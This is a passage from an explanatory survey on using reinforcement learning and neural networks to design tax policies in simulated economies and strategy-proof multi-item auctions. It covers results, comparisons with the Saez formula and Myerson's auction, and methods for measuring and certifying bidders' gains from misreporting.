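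Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar tax schedules, but schedules for different maps and objectives differed considerably. The 2020 version also described a different pattern, with a higher top rate than the alternatives and larger net subsidies for low incomes. There is therefore only weak evidence for a general lesson about the shape of a good tax. Zheng and colleagues say that the simulation is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned rates.

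### Moving income from one year to another

The workers also learned to reduce their tax by changing when they earned. This is possible whenever a high bracket has a lower rate than the one beneath it. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins of a year's income and 20% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 in tax. If she earns nothing in one year and 320 in the other, she pays 80 on the first 160 coins and 32 on the rest, or 112 in total. Under a tax whose rates rise with income, bunching her earnings would raise her tax, and Zheng and colleagues saw no bunching under the US-style tax.

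This behaviour is called tax gaming rather than evasion because the workers cannot hide income. It reduced the revenue from the learned tax, but that tax still raised more than the others. Its designer had trained against workers who were already shifting their income, so its scores include the loss. However, the workers could not move abroad, set up companies or lie about their earnings, so the gains are weak evidence of how the schedule would perform against people who could.

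### How far this beats tax theory

To apply the Saez formula, Zheng and colleagues needed a value for the elasticity. They first estimated it in a standard way, by running the economy under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed, and got about 0.87. They then tried the formula with many elasticities and found that welfare was highest at about 3. With G at 0.25 and a at 2, as above, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the marginal rate from 30% to 11%.

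They attribute much of the gap to trade between workers. When the designer raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though neither earned nearly enough to pay the higher rate. Saez's derivation does not account for such effects. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because total income under a flat tax already reflects some of the lost trade. Shifting income between years, or using one elasticity for everyone, may also have contributed.

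All the reported gains are over the Saez formula with its best elasticity, which favored the formula. But the formula is meant for an economy with a single decision, and the researchers put it at a disadvantage by applying it to ten years of trading. Its failure to find the best tax there does not contradict the theory, but it does count against using the static formula for practical advice where people trade and plan ahead. A better theoretical benchmark was hard to find, since tax theory has no ready formula for so many periods.

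The AI Economist's designer can change its rates every year in response to prices and to what each worker owns, while the formula uses only the recent distribution of incomes. Some of the gain could come from this extra information rather than from a better schedule. Comparing the designer with the best seven fixed rates, found by direct search, would have helped to separate the two effects, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

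Tacchetti and colleagues object that the learned policy would be hard to adopt because few governments would consider its marginal rates, which exceeded 50% at every level of income and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. These rates are less harsh than they look because the policy returns all the revenue to workers in equal shares. If four workers earn 20, 20, 60 and 300 coins and pay a flat 50%, the tax raises 200 coins and each worker receives 50. A worker who earns 20 coins pays 10 and ends up with 60. But a low earner who faces a rate of 80% still keeps only a fifth of any extra earnings, and real governments spend most of their revenue on things other than equal payments. High rates can also arise without machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues observe that Saez's own optimal rates range from about 20% to 80%, depending on the elasticity.

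A deeper disagreement concerns what the simulated workers can stand in for. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids this problem, since the workers adapt to every tax. That is true inside the simulation, but the researchers chose the workers' utility function and possible actions, and these stay the same whatever the tax. The team adjusted labour costs and skills so that incomes roughly resembled the US distribution in 2018, but did not fit the workers' behaviour to data, and warned against applying the results to real economies. The 2020 version did include a test with human players, described in a later section.

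*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", which seems right. It adds that the researchers did not specify which equilibrium the training should reach or test whether a different starting point would lead to a different one. Repeated runs gave similar results, but this is only partly reassuring because every run began with the same tax-free phase. In Curry and colleagues' simulated economy, a version with foreign trade settled into several quite different outcomes.

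### From ten workers to ten thousand households

Experiments in later simulators have confirmed that a learned tax can score higher than standard alternatives on the objective it was trained on, and that simulated taxpayers will find ways to pay less. Because these simulators use different economies, taxes and objectives from the AI Economist, the results don't confirm its tax schedule or the size of its gains.

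*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grid of wood and stone with a Bewley–Aiyagari model, which economists use to study inequality. Households' earning power varies randomly, and they can protect themselves only by saving. They choose how much to save and how many hours to work. A firm turns their labour and capital into goods, and a bank lends their savings to the firm and the government. The initial state of the economy comes from the 2022 US Survey of Consumer Finances, and the simulator can simulate up to 10,000 households.

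The government now sets income tax with two numbers, τ and ξ, instead of a rate for each bracket. Someone with income i keeps (1 − τ)i^(1−ξ)/(1 − ξ) after income tax. With ξ = 0 this is a flat tax at rate τ, and a higher ξ makes the tax more progressive. The government also chooses two numbers for a wealth tax and one for public spending. It sees only the wage and averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50% of households.

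Mi and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms with a genetic algorithm and with an economy without taxes. When the objective was household welfare and there were 100 households, all seven did far better than the genetic algorithm and the untaxed economy. The results for economic output were mixed. With ten households, the genetic algorithm reached more than five times the output per head of the best learning algorithm. With 100, it was close behind the best learning algorithms and ahead of several others. The case for learning is strongest in large economies, because the genetic algorithm gave no result with 1,000 households or more, whereas two of the learning algorithms still worked with 10,000.

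The households in TaxAI also reduced their tax bills. Those trained by one of the learning algorithms paid less tax than households following random or genetically evolved strategies, and had much higher utility. Mi and colleagues call this tax evasion, but the households could not misreport their income. They worked and consumed less, which is the ordinary response to taxation that an elasticity measures.

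TaxAI's first tests did not include the Saez formula. Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added it in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*. They used the simulator to test the mean-field method described earlier, in which each household responds to the overall distribution of behaviour. The designer's objective was economic output. The results below are for 100 households.

| Tax policy | Output per head (Saez = 1) | Income Gini | Household welfare (best possible = 100) | Years the economy lasted (maximum 300) |
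|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | almost 0 | 0.89 | 33 | 1 |
| US federal tax | 0.2 | 0.40 | 94 | 290 |
| Saez formula | 1 | 0.21 | 74 | 300 |
| AI Economist | almost 0 | 0.88 | 73 | 1 |
| AI Economist, pretrained on real data | 1.8 | 0.54 | 97 | 300 |
| Mean-field method | 4.1 | 0.52 | 97 | 300 |

The mean-field designer produced about four times as much output as the Saez formula, which weighs extra revenue against lost earnings rather than maximising output. The Saez formula led to much lower inequality. The AI Economist's method collapsed within a year unless the researchers first trained it to imitate real data, though this may be due as much to their version of the method as to the original. With this pretraining, it matched the mean-field method on household welfare.

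The simulator's absolute numbers depend so heavily on its settings that ratios between policies are hard to interpret. Under the US federal tax, the simulated economy lasted 290 years with 100 households but only one year with 1,000. Output per head was 9.6 trillion under the mean-field method, against about 17 million for the best algorithm in the original TaxAI tests with the same number of households.

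Mi and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated households with behavioural clones of real ones. The clones ended up with less wealth and lower utility than the households that had trained with the designer, and total output was lower when there were more clones. The researchers conclude that governments should encourage people to adopt the learned behaviour. A less optimistic reading is that the tax would lose some of its advantage among people who don't act as the households did in training.

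The Saez formula has had opposite effects on inequality in different simulators. In the TaxAI comparison with 100 households, it produced the most equal incomes of any policy. In *EconGym* (2025), a newer testbed for economic policies, it raised output by about 5% compared with fiscal policy taken from real data, but it also raised the Gini index from 0.37 to 0.48. Adding a central bank that followed historical data brought the Gini index back down to 0.38 but cut output by more than a fifth. A learned tax that outperforms the Saez formula in one simulator may therefore be outperforming a rather different policy from the one the formula produces in another. In one setting of *LLM Economist* (2025), a Saez schedule did better than a language-model designer.

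There is better evidence that learning households can behave as economic theory predicts. The survey describes MARL-BC, a 2026 simulator by Gabriele and colleagues, in which a single learning household reproduces the textbook solution for saving and work. With 529 households, it reproduces the distribution of wealth in the Krusell–Smith model, a standard benchmark for economies with unequal households. These experiments did not involve designing a tax, but they check the participants' learning against known results, as the one-step economy did for the designer's.

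Recent work has mostly added new policies and more governments. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends TaxAI to a universal basic income. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) study governments that compete for capital. Each government taxes its own households, and it loses capital if its capital tax is above the average. For example, if two governments tax capital at 30% and 20%, the first is 5 percentage points above the average, and with a sensitivity of 0.5 it loses 2.5% of its capital in that period. Each government therefore has to learn how both its rivals and its own households will respond.

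Their training method resembles the AI Economist's. The sensitivity of capital to taxes starts low and rises gradually, and each government keeps its policy fixed for several steps while households respond. With two governments, this gave 4.1% more output and about 5% lower Gini indices for income and wealth than letting every government and household learn independently. This compares two ways of training the same kind of designer, so it supports the staged method but does not show that the resulting taxes are better than existing ones.

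## How do neural networks learn auction rules?

Learned auction rules are easier to judge than learned taxes. Nobody knows the best tax for the larger simulated economies, but theorists have proved which auction is best in several small cases, and researchers can estimate how much each bidder would gain by lying. Neural networks are most useful for designing auctions that sell several items at once, where Myerson's solution no longer applies.

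### Why two items are harder than one

Suppose a seller has two items and one buyer, whose values for the items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The pair is worth the sum of those values to her. Selling the items separately at Myerson's price of 0.5 each earns 0.5 in total on average. Selling them only as a pair, at about 0.816, earns 0.544, because a low value for one item often comes with a higher value for the other, which makes the sum easier to predict. The best rule combines the two approaches, charging 2/3 for either item alone and about 0.862 for both, and earns about 0.55.

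With one item, the buyer can misreport only one number, her value for it, and Myerson's virtual value accounts for this. With two items, she can also overstate one value while understating the other. Which lie tempts her most depends on the rule and on the distribution of values, and nobody has found a general formula like the virtual value for this case. The best rule may include lotteries, such as a 50% chance of getting an item at a reduced price. With several bidders, each bidder's options also depend on what the others take.

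### Measuring the temptation to lie

In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) used a neural network called RegretNet to search for multi-item auctions. They trained it to maximise revenue while reducing *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting their valuations when the other bids are held fixed.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and her rival bids 0.5. In a pay-your-bid auction, an honest bid wins but earns her nothing, while a bid just above 0.5 earns almost 0.3. Her regret is therefore 0.3. In a second-price auction, she pays 0.5 and earns 0.3 by bidding honestly, and no other bid earns more, so her regret is 0.

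RegretNet uses the average of this quantity over all the values that bidders might have:

rgt_i(w) = E[ max over v′ of u_i(v_i; v′, v_−i) − u_i(v_i; v_i, v_−i) ]

Here w stands for the network's parameters, v_i for bidder i's true values, v_−i for the other bidders' values, and v′ for a possible misreport. The first u_i is bidder i's payoff from the best misreport, and the second is her payoff from reporting honestly. If every combination of values can occur, an auction is strategy-proof when this average is zero for every bidder. In a pay-your-bid auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, each bidder's average regret is 1/6.

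### Training RegretNet

RegretNet consists of two networks that each take all the bids as input. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. For any item, these probabilities and the chance that the seller keeps it add up to 1, so the auction never sells the same item twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and she pays that fraction of the value she reported for her allocation. If she bids 0.8 for an item, has a 50% chance of getting it and her fraction is 0.6, she pays 0.24. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her allocation is worth to her on average.

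The training program repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 sets of values from the known distribution and treat them as honest bids.
2. For every bidder in every set, start from some misreport and improve it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that raises her payoff.
3. Calculate revenue from the honest bids, and regret from the misreports.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the loss below.
5. After every 100 adjustments, increase the penalty on each bidder's regret in proportion to the regret that remains.

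The loss is

C(w) = −revenue(w) + Σ λ_i · rgt_i(w) + (ρ/2) · (Σ rgt_i(w))²

where λ_i is the penalty on bidder i's regret and ρ sets the strength of an extra penalty on total regret. Step 5 adds ρ · rgt_i to each λ_i.

To see why the penalties have to grow, suppose the network could choose only between a pay-your-bid auction and a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. With two uniform bidders who report honestly, the auctions earn 0.667 and 0.417 on average. If each λ_i starts at 0 and ρ is 1, their losses are −0.611 and −0.417, so training favours the pay-your-bid auction. But that auction's regret adds 1/6 to each λ_i at every penalty update. After four updates its loss is −0.389, which is higher than the second-price auction's, so training favours the second-price auction instead.

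The search for misreports plays the role that learning participants play in the tax simulations. It is simpler because it only looks for one bidder's best lie while everyone else is honest. If no bidder can gain by lying, honest bidding is already an equilibrium, so the designer does not have to track how participants adjust to one another.

### RegretNet's first results

Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 sets of values and tested on 10,000 new ones, searching for misreports much more thoroughly in testing than in training. The table gives their results for one buyer and two items, in five cases where theorists had already found the best auction. Measured regret was below 0.001 in all five.

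| Distribution of values | Best possible revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both between 0 and 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| One between 4 and 16, the other between 4 and 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Both between 0 and 1, with a sum of at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Both between 0 and 1; the buyer wants only one item | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Both between 2 and 3; the buyer wants only one item | 2.137 | 2.137 |

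The learned rules also allocated the items much as the auctions proven optimal do. Two of the revenues are slightly above the most that any strategy-proof auction can earn, which Dütting and colleagues attribute to the small remaining regret.

For two bidders and two items, with all values uniform between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier search limited to strategy-proof rules of a particular form. The researchers thought regret was unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since it had added only about 0.004 to revenue in the first case of the table.

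RegretNet also handled larger problems than linear programming could. With two bidders and three items, the linear program had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, even after the researchers rounded every value to one of five levels. Solving it took 69 hours, and because of the rounding, the resulting auction had a regret of 0.019 and charged some bidders more than their values. RegretNet took about nine hours on the same problem and kept regret below 0.001. Even with five bidders and ten items, training took less than 13 hours.

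Because of this flexibility, RegretNet cannot guarantee that honesty is a bidder's best choice. Its reported regret comes from a search that may miss the most profitable lie, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that such searches systematically underestimate regret. Other designs avoid the problem by restricting the network to rules under which a bidder can never gain by lying.

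### A menu for one buyer

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns a menu of options. Each option sets a probability of receiving each item and a total price. The buyer reports her values, and the program gives her the option that is best for her under those values. Her report doesn't change the menu, so lying can't get her a better option.

The best rule in the earlier two-item example is a menu of this kind: nothing for 0, either item for 2/3, or both for 0.862. A buyer with values of 0.7 and 0.3 gains 0.033 from the first item alone and 0.138 from the pair, so she gets the pair. If her second value is only 0.1, the pair costs more than it is worth to her, so she gets just the first item.

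In general, if option j gives the items with probabilities a_j at price p_j, an honest buyer's payoff is

u(v) = max(0, max over j of (a_j · v − p_j)).

Training adjusts up to 1,000 sets of probabilities and prices to raise revenue. During training, a *softmax* replaces the buyer's definite choice and gives every option some probability, with the best options getting by far the most. Demand then falls smoothly as prices rise, so the gradient includes lost sales. Without the softmax, the gradient would include only the extra revenue from a higher price, repeating the earlier tax designer's mistake.

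RochetNet came within 0.002 of the best possible revenue in all five cases in the table, with no regret, and took under ten minutes for each. Dütting and colleagues also used it to test a conjecture about the values at which a buyer should get nothing. In the example, the buyer gets nothing when the value of each item is below 2/3 and their sum is below 0.862. These values form a pentagon when plotted. The learned menus also produced a pentagon, sometimes a degenerate one, for every distribution the team tried.

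RochetNet handles only one buyer, unless the seller can copy the goods without limit, as with software. Each sale is a separate problem in that case. When items are scarce, two buyers may choose the same one.

### Affine maximisers

Vickrey's second-price auction extends to several items as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and charges each bidder whatever her presence costs the others. An *affine maximiser* adds numbers that the designer can tune. From a list of possible allocations, it chooses the A that maximises

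Σ w_i · b_i(A) + λ(A),

where b_i(A) is the value that bidder i reports for the allocation, w_i is a weight on that bidder, and λ(A) is a bonus for the allocation. (This λ has nothing to do with RegretNet's penalties.) Bidder k then pays

p_k = (1/w_k) · [best score without k − score of the chosen A without k's part].

With one item, equal weights of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 for not selling, this is the second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. If the bids are 0.8 and 0.3, the three possible scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the higher bidder wins. Without her, the best score would be the 0.5 for not selling, so she pays 0.5.

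A bidder never gains by lying about her values. Her payoff after paying is the chosen allocation's score at her true values, divided by her weight, minus an amount that her report cannot change. She therefore does best when the auction chooses the allocation with the highest score at her true values, and an honest report makes it do so.

Listing every possible allocation is impractical for large auctions, since three bidders and ten items already allow more than a million. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents AMenuNet, a neural network that proposes a short list of allocations, along with the weights and bonuses. Its inputs are public information about the bidders and items, never the bids, so the auction remains strategy-proof.

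The class of affine maximisers excludes some profitable auction rules. In one test with three bidders and three items, AMenuNet sometimes gave a bidder an item that was worth nothing to her. Duan and colleagues cite a theorem that, with some qualifications, every strategy-proof multi-item auction is almost an affine maximiser. Those qualifications seem to matter for revenue, because auctions outside the class have earned noticeably more.

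### Menus for several bidders

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives each bidder a separate menu that depends on the other bids but not on her own. Every strategy-proof auction can be described this way, so in principle the approach excludes none of them. The difficulty is making sure that no two bidders choose the same item.

Suppose Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 0.75 for one item, and the network has learned to offer it to each of them at 90% of the other's bid. Anna's price is 0.675 and Ben's is 0.72, so both want to buy. Tossing a coin between them would not be strategy-proof, because Anna could gain by raising her bid to 0.9. This would push Ben's price above his value, so she would be certain to get the item, still at 0.675. One repair is to raise Anna's price to Ben's bid divided by 0.9, or 0.833. Then only Ben buys at these bids, and at most one of them buys at any other bids.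 Each bidder's price still depends only on the other's bid, so the rule is strategy-proof.

GemNet makes such repairs in two stages. A penalty during training discourages menus that lead bidders to choose the same item, and a second program corrects the remaining conflicts. This program goes through a grid of possible values and finds the smallest price changes that make each bidder prefer an option compatible with the others' choices. To cover values between grid points, GemNet limits how quickly the network's output can change and leaves a safety margin at every grid point.

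With two bidders, two items and 10,000 grid points per bidder, the basic version of this correction would take about three years to compute. Shortcuts that use the nearly correct learned menus cut that to about an hour. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, and the safety margins reduce revenue somewhat. GemNet also applies only to bidders who add up the values of their items or who want just one item.

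| Auction (values uniform between 0 and 1) | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 2.083 | 1.592 |
| AMenuNet | 0.863 | 2.277 | 1.632 |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 2.310 | 1.675 |
| RegretNet or its successor RegretFormer, whichever earned more | 0.908 | 2.437 | 1.681 |

These revenues come from Wang and colleagues' main comparison. Elsewhere they give 0.898 for GemNet with two items, which must be a mistake because it exceeds the upper bound of 0.892 mentioned earlier. They also give 1.655 for three bidders, which would not change the ranking.

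The 0.908 in the last row is above the same upper bound, so no strategy-proof auction could earn it, yet the measured regret was only 0.0005. Either very small violations of strategy-proofness can add a surprising amount of revenue, or the search missed some profitable lies.

A problem with a known answer provides stronger evidence for GemNet. Two bidders value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 7 otherwise. GemNet reached the best possible revenue of 12.740, while AMenuNet earned 10.285, less than separate Myerson auctions. The price correction even raised GemNet's revenue, from 12.708 to 12.740. But a linear program can also solve this case, because each item has only two possible values. For continuous values, GemNet's revenue shows what a strategy-proof auction can achieve, but not how much more is possible.

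### Selling to one buyer at a time

Another way to stop bidders choosing the same item is to approach them in turn. In a *sequential price mechanism*, each bidder sees a price for every remaining item, buys what she wants and leaves. The prices do not depend on anything she says, and she gains nothing by refusing an item she wants at its price.

Suppose a seller offers one item to two buyers in turn, each at a set price, and the buyers' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the first buyer refuses, the best price for the second is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. The seller can charge the first buyer more than 0.5 because a refusal still leaves the chance to sell to the second. If the first price is p, expected revenue is p(1 − p) + 0.25p, which reaches its maximum of 0.391 at p = 0.625. This is about 6% less than the 0.417 from Myerson's auction, because the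 seller cannot compare the two buyers' bids before choosing a winner.

With many buyers and items, there are too many possible combinations of remaining buyers and unsold items to calculate every price this way. Brero and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each situation, like the 0.25 in the example, from simulated sales.

The learner can also use a refusal as evidence about the next buyer's value. Suppose the two buyers always have the same value. After the first buyer refuses a price of 0.625, the second accepts a price of 0.5 only if the shared value is between 0.5 and 0.625, and the two prices together earn 0.297. The best prices in this case are 2/3 and then 1/3, which earn 0.333.

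### When bidders' values are related

In an ordinary auction, Myerson's method can fail when bidders' values are related. If Anna's and Ben's values tend to move together, the seller can learn something about Ben's value from Anna's bid, and must recalculate his virtual value whenever her bid changes. Anna might then lose the item by raising her bid, in which case the auction is not strategy-proof. Even approximating the best deterministic rule is NP-hard for three or more bidders with related values.

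In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) train a very small network to imitate this flawed rule. The network is too simple to copy all of the rule's small irregularities, so it often learns a version in which a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser. A mixed-integer program then checks every possible bid, not just a sample. If it finds a violation, the researchers can add it to the training data or start again with a different random network. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price to a level above which she would always win.

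The original rule, though not strategy-proof, gives an upper limit on revenue. Across 17 distributions with two bidders, the repaired auctions earned on average 0.26% less than this limit. A second-price auction with the best reserve fell 4.2% short, and a version of RegretNet that the team had made exactly strategy-proof fell 2.7% short. With five bidders, the gaps were 0.87%, 2.4% and 2.8%, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair to RegretNet, because the checking method also forced its allocation network to be very small. This size restriction is the approach's main drawback. The approach so far covers only a single item or several identical ones, and it excludes lotteries, which can raise revenue when values are related.

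### Auctions for whole feeds

An ad's chance of being clicked in a social media feed depends on the posts around it. A higher bid could move an ad for hiking boots up the page but away from a friend's hiking photos, reducing its clicks. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) combines a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with VCG payments to arrange ads and posts together.

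The transformer proposes a set of complete feeds without access to the bids. The auction then chooses the feed with the highest total value to advertisers and users, and charges VCG payments calculated within that set. This is an affine maximiser with equal weights, in which the posts' value to users is the bonus. The researchers train the transformer by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the value of the best feed in the set, averaged over eight random draws of the bids. A set of near-identical feeds would score poorly, because a feed that suits one draw may not suit another.

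In the main test, each feed contained 18 posts and six of ten possible advertisements, which allows about 10²⁶ arrangements. MIRT produced a total value of 32.1 with only 32 proposals and 32.5 with 256. CGA and NGA, two earlier neural methods that are only approximately strategy-proof, both produced about 31.1, and advertisers could gain more than 10% by misreporting under them. A simple method that ranks items without looking at bids, then adds random variations, reached 30.7, so MIRT's advantage over it was about 5%.

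Advertisers paid less than under CGA (2.8 with 256 proposals, compared with 3.3), so a platform would give up some revenue in this setting. All the tests used synthetic users and the researchers' own adaptations of CGA and NGA. MIRT's guarantee of honest bidding also assumes that the platform knows the click rates. If the platform mispredicts how often people will click on an advertisement in different feeds, the advertiser may again have a reason to bid dishonestly.

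## How much can bidders gain by lying to a learned auction?

The regret that researchers report for a learned auction is only the gain from the best lie their search found. So a reported regret of 0.001 means that bidders can gain at least about 0.001 on average by lying.

### Why a search can miss the best lie

The usual search, which improves random misreports in small steps, stops at the top of whichever hill it started on.

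Suppose a bidder earns 0.05 by bidding honestly and 0.06 by bidding slightly less. A flaw in the trained network would let her earn 0.25 by bidding above 0.95, so her regret is 0.20. If the slope up to the flaw begins at 0.9, one in ten random starting bids leads the search to it, and the others give a measured regret of 0.01. If the flaw appears only when she bids above 0.9 on all ten items, one random start in ten billion leads to it.

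Trying every possible lie would avoid this problem, but the number of lies grows exponentially with the number of items. You et al. divide the range of bids for each item into 1,000 values, so a bidder has a million possible reports with two items and 10³⁰ with ten. An exhaustive search of the two-item case took them between 10 and 86 hours, depending on the number of bidders.

### The same auctions under different searches

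You et al. re-tested RegretNet and three later models. ALGnet trains the auction against a second network that generates false bids. RegretFormer uses the attention layers of a transformer, and CITransNet is a transformer that also takes public information about bidders and items as input.

Each model has its own standard search. RegretNet's search uses 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps, and RegretFormer's uses one start and 1,000 steps. ALGnet's uses 300 starts and 300 steps, with a step size a hundredth of the others'. The table shows what happened when You et al. swapped these settings between models, for three bidders and ten items with values uniform between 0 and 1.

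| Model | Regret with RegretNet's search | With ALGnet's search | With RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's measured regret was 28 times higher under ALGnet's search settings than under its own. You et al. attribute this to ALGnet's smaller steps, and large steps can jump over a narrow peak. But on RegretNet, the same small steps found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own search found, probably because 300 of them don't move a report very far. None of the three searches was best for every model, so a low figure from one search could mean that the auction is good or that the search missed profitable lies.

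Searching for longer also raises the regret found. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starts and 100 steps took 3 hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 217 hours and found 0.00524, about 35 times as much. That comparison overstates a little how much ALGnet's standard search misses, because the standard search takes 300 steps and found 0.0026, about half the final figure. Most of the increase came from taking more steps, since a search with 300 starts and 500 steps found 0.0048 in 15 hours.

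### Starting from lies about one item

You et al. also propose a check that needs much less computation. For each item, they try all 1,000 possible bids while keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. With ten items, this takes 10,000 trials instead of 10³⁰. The largest gain is a lower bound on her regret, because she might gain more by lying about several items at once. With three bidders and ten items, this bound was 0.00217 for ALGnet, higher than the 0.00156 from ALGnet's own search.

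Adding up the gains for all the items gives another estimate of regret, but not a bound. Suppose a bidder's best lie about one item gains 0.02 and her best lie about another gains 0.03. Her regret is at least 0.03. It could be less than the sum, 0.05, if the two lies interfere with each other, or much more if some lie helps her only when she misreports both items.

The guided search uses these one-item lies as starting points for the usual small steps. One start combines the best lie for every item, and each of the others contains one of those lies, so ten items need only 11 starts. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 240 random starts. On ALGnet auctions with two items, the guided search came within 0.00001 of the exhaustive one. With five bidders and ten items, it matched the 217-hour result in 1.2 hours. The researchers did not run an exhaustive check on RegretFormer, so its regret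 could be even higher than the guided search found.

### What the extra revenue is worth

The next table gives revenue and regret for three bidders and ten items. The revenue figures assume that everyone bids honestly.

| Auction | Revenue | Regret with the model's own search | Regret with the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item | 5.31 | 0 | 0 |
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
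| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.366 |

RegretFormer appears to earn 12% more than RegretNet, but its regret is 71 times the figure from its own search for profitable lies. The highest of three bidders' values for an item averages 0.75, so the ten items are worth at most 7.5 to the winners on average. Honest bidders pay 6.18 in total, which leaves them at most 1.32, or 0.44 each. If the regret of 0.366 is an average per bidder, as is usual in this literature, a bidder could raise her payoff by more than 80% by lying. She seems unlikely to keep bidding honestly, so the extra revenue is probably not real.

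Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), who developed RegretFormer, had looked for this problem in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*. They tested each network with lies that had worked on other networks, and found no sign that they had underestimated RegretFormer's regret. The same test exposed inflated revenue in another model, EquivariantNet. But all the lies came from similar searches, and the test could miss the best lie against RegretFormer if that lie doesn't work on the other networks. Ivanov and colleagues also accept that classic strategy-proof auctions may be better when any incentive to lie is highly undesirable.

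Small auctions had underestimated regret too. With two bidders and two items, the guided search raised RegretFormer's measured regret from 0.0006 to 0.022. The missed lies may explain how RegretFormer had earned more in this setting than any strategy-proof auction could, with almost no measured regret. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.0002 to 0.0048 with three bidders and ten items. RegretNet did best, and its regret barely changed in any test, though its advantage over separate Myerson auctions is only about 4%.

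Revenue can also show that bidders can gain by lying, even if no one has found a profitable lie. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, calculate a ceiling on what any strategy-proof auction can earn, so an auction that earns more can't be strategy-proof. They train a neural network to choose a weight for every possible lie. If the weights balance in a particular way, they give each bidder a virtual value for each item, much like Myerson's. The ceiling is the sum, over all items, of the average highest virtual value, with negative values counted as zero.

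For two bidders and two uniform items, the revenue ceiling is 0.892. RegretFormer exceeded it, and GemNet's auction comes within 1.8% of it. Bidders may still gain by lying in an auction that earns less than the ceiling. In one case with a known optimum of 6.722, RegretNet earned 6.680 and had a measured violation of 0.0094.

The paper that introduced ALGnet, *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), has a formula for converting regret into lost revenue. The idea is easiest to see with one buyer. Treat the auction as a menu, cut every price by a fraction ε, and let the buyer choose. She may switch to a cheaper option, but for every unit by which the original price is lower, she gives up ε of discount. If her regret is r, she will therefore switch to an option at most r/ε cheaper. With average revenue P and average regret R, the new menu is strategy-proof and earns at least

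(1 − ε)(P − R/ε).

The best choice of ε is √(R/P), which gives a guaranteed revenue of (√P − √R)². For RegretNet with one buyer and two items, P is 0.553 and R is 0.00023, so the guaranteed revenue is 0.531. Even a regret this small can account for up to 4% of revenue, because the formula depends on its square root. The true optimum is about 0.55, so the actual inflation was much smaller. With several bidders the formula is only a rough guide, but applying it reverses the ranking in the table, lowering RegretFormer's revenue from 6.18 to about 3.5 and RegretNet's from 5.54 to about 5.35.

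### Proving that no better lie exists

Formal certification replaces the search with a proof. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that many networks consist of units that output either their input or zero. A yes-or-no variable for each unit is enough to describe such a network exactly, so a mixed-integer solver can find the bidder's best lie and prove that no other lie is better.

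RegretNet needs some changes before this works. Curry and colleagues replaced the softmax in its allocation network with a piecewise-linear function. In their fastest version, they also replaced the guarantee that honest bidders never pay more than their allocation is worth with a penalty during training. The resulting networks overcharged honest bidders in about 5% of cases, by tiny amounts.

The ordinary search found only about 60–80% of the certified regret on average. In one auction with two bidders and two items, it found a regret of 0.008 for the first bidder, while the solver found 0.013. At a few sets of values, a bidder could gain about 0.1, well above the average.

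Each certificate covers one bidder at one set of values. With two bidders and three items, a certificate took 161 seconds on average, so checking a thousand sets of values for one bidder would take about 45 hours and leave all other sets unchecked. Single-item auctions are easier because the solver only has to prove that a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser, which it can do for all bids at once. Guo and colleagues took 21 to 100 minutes to prove this for a small version of RegretNet with five bidders.

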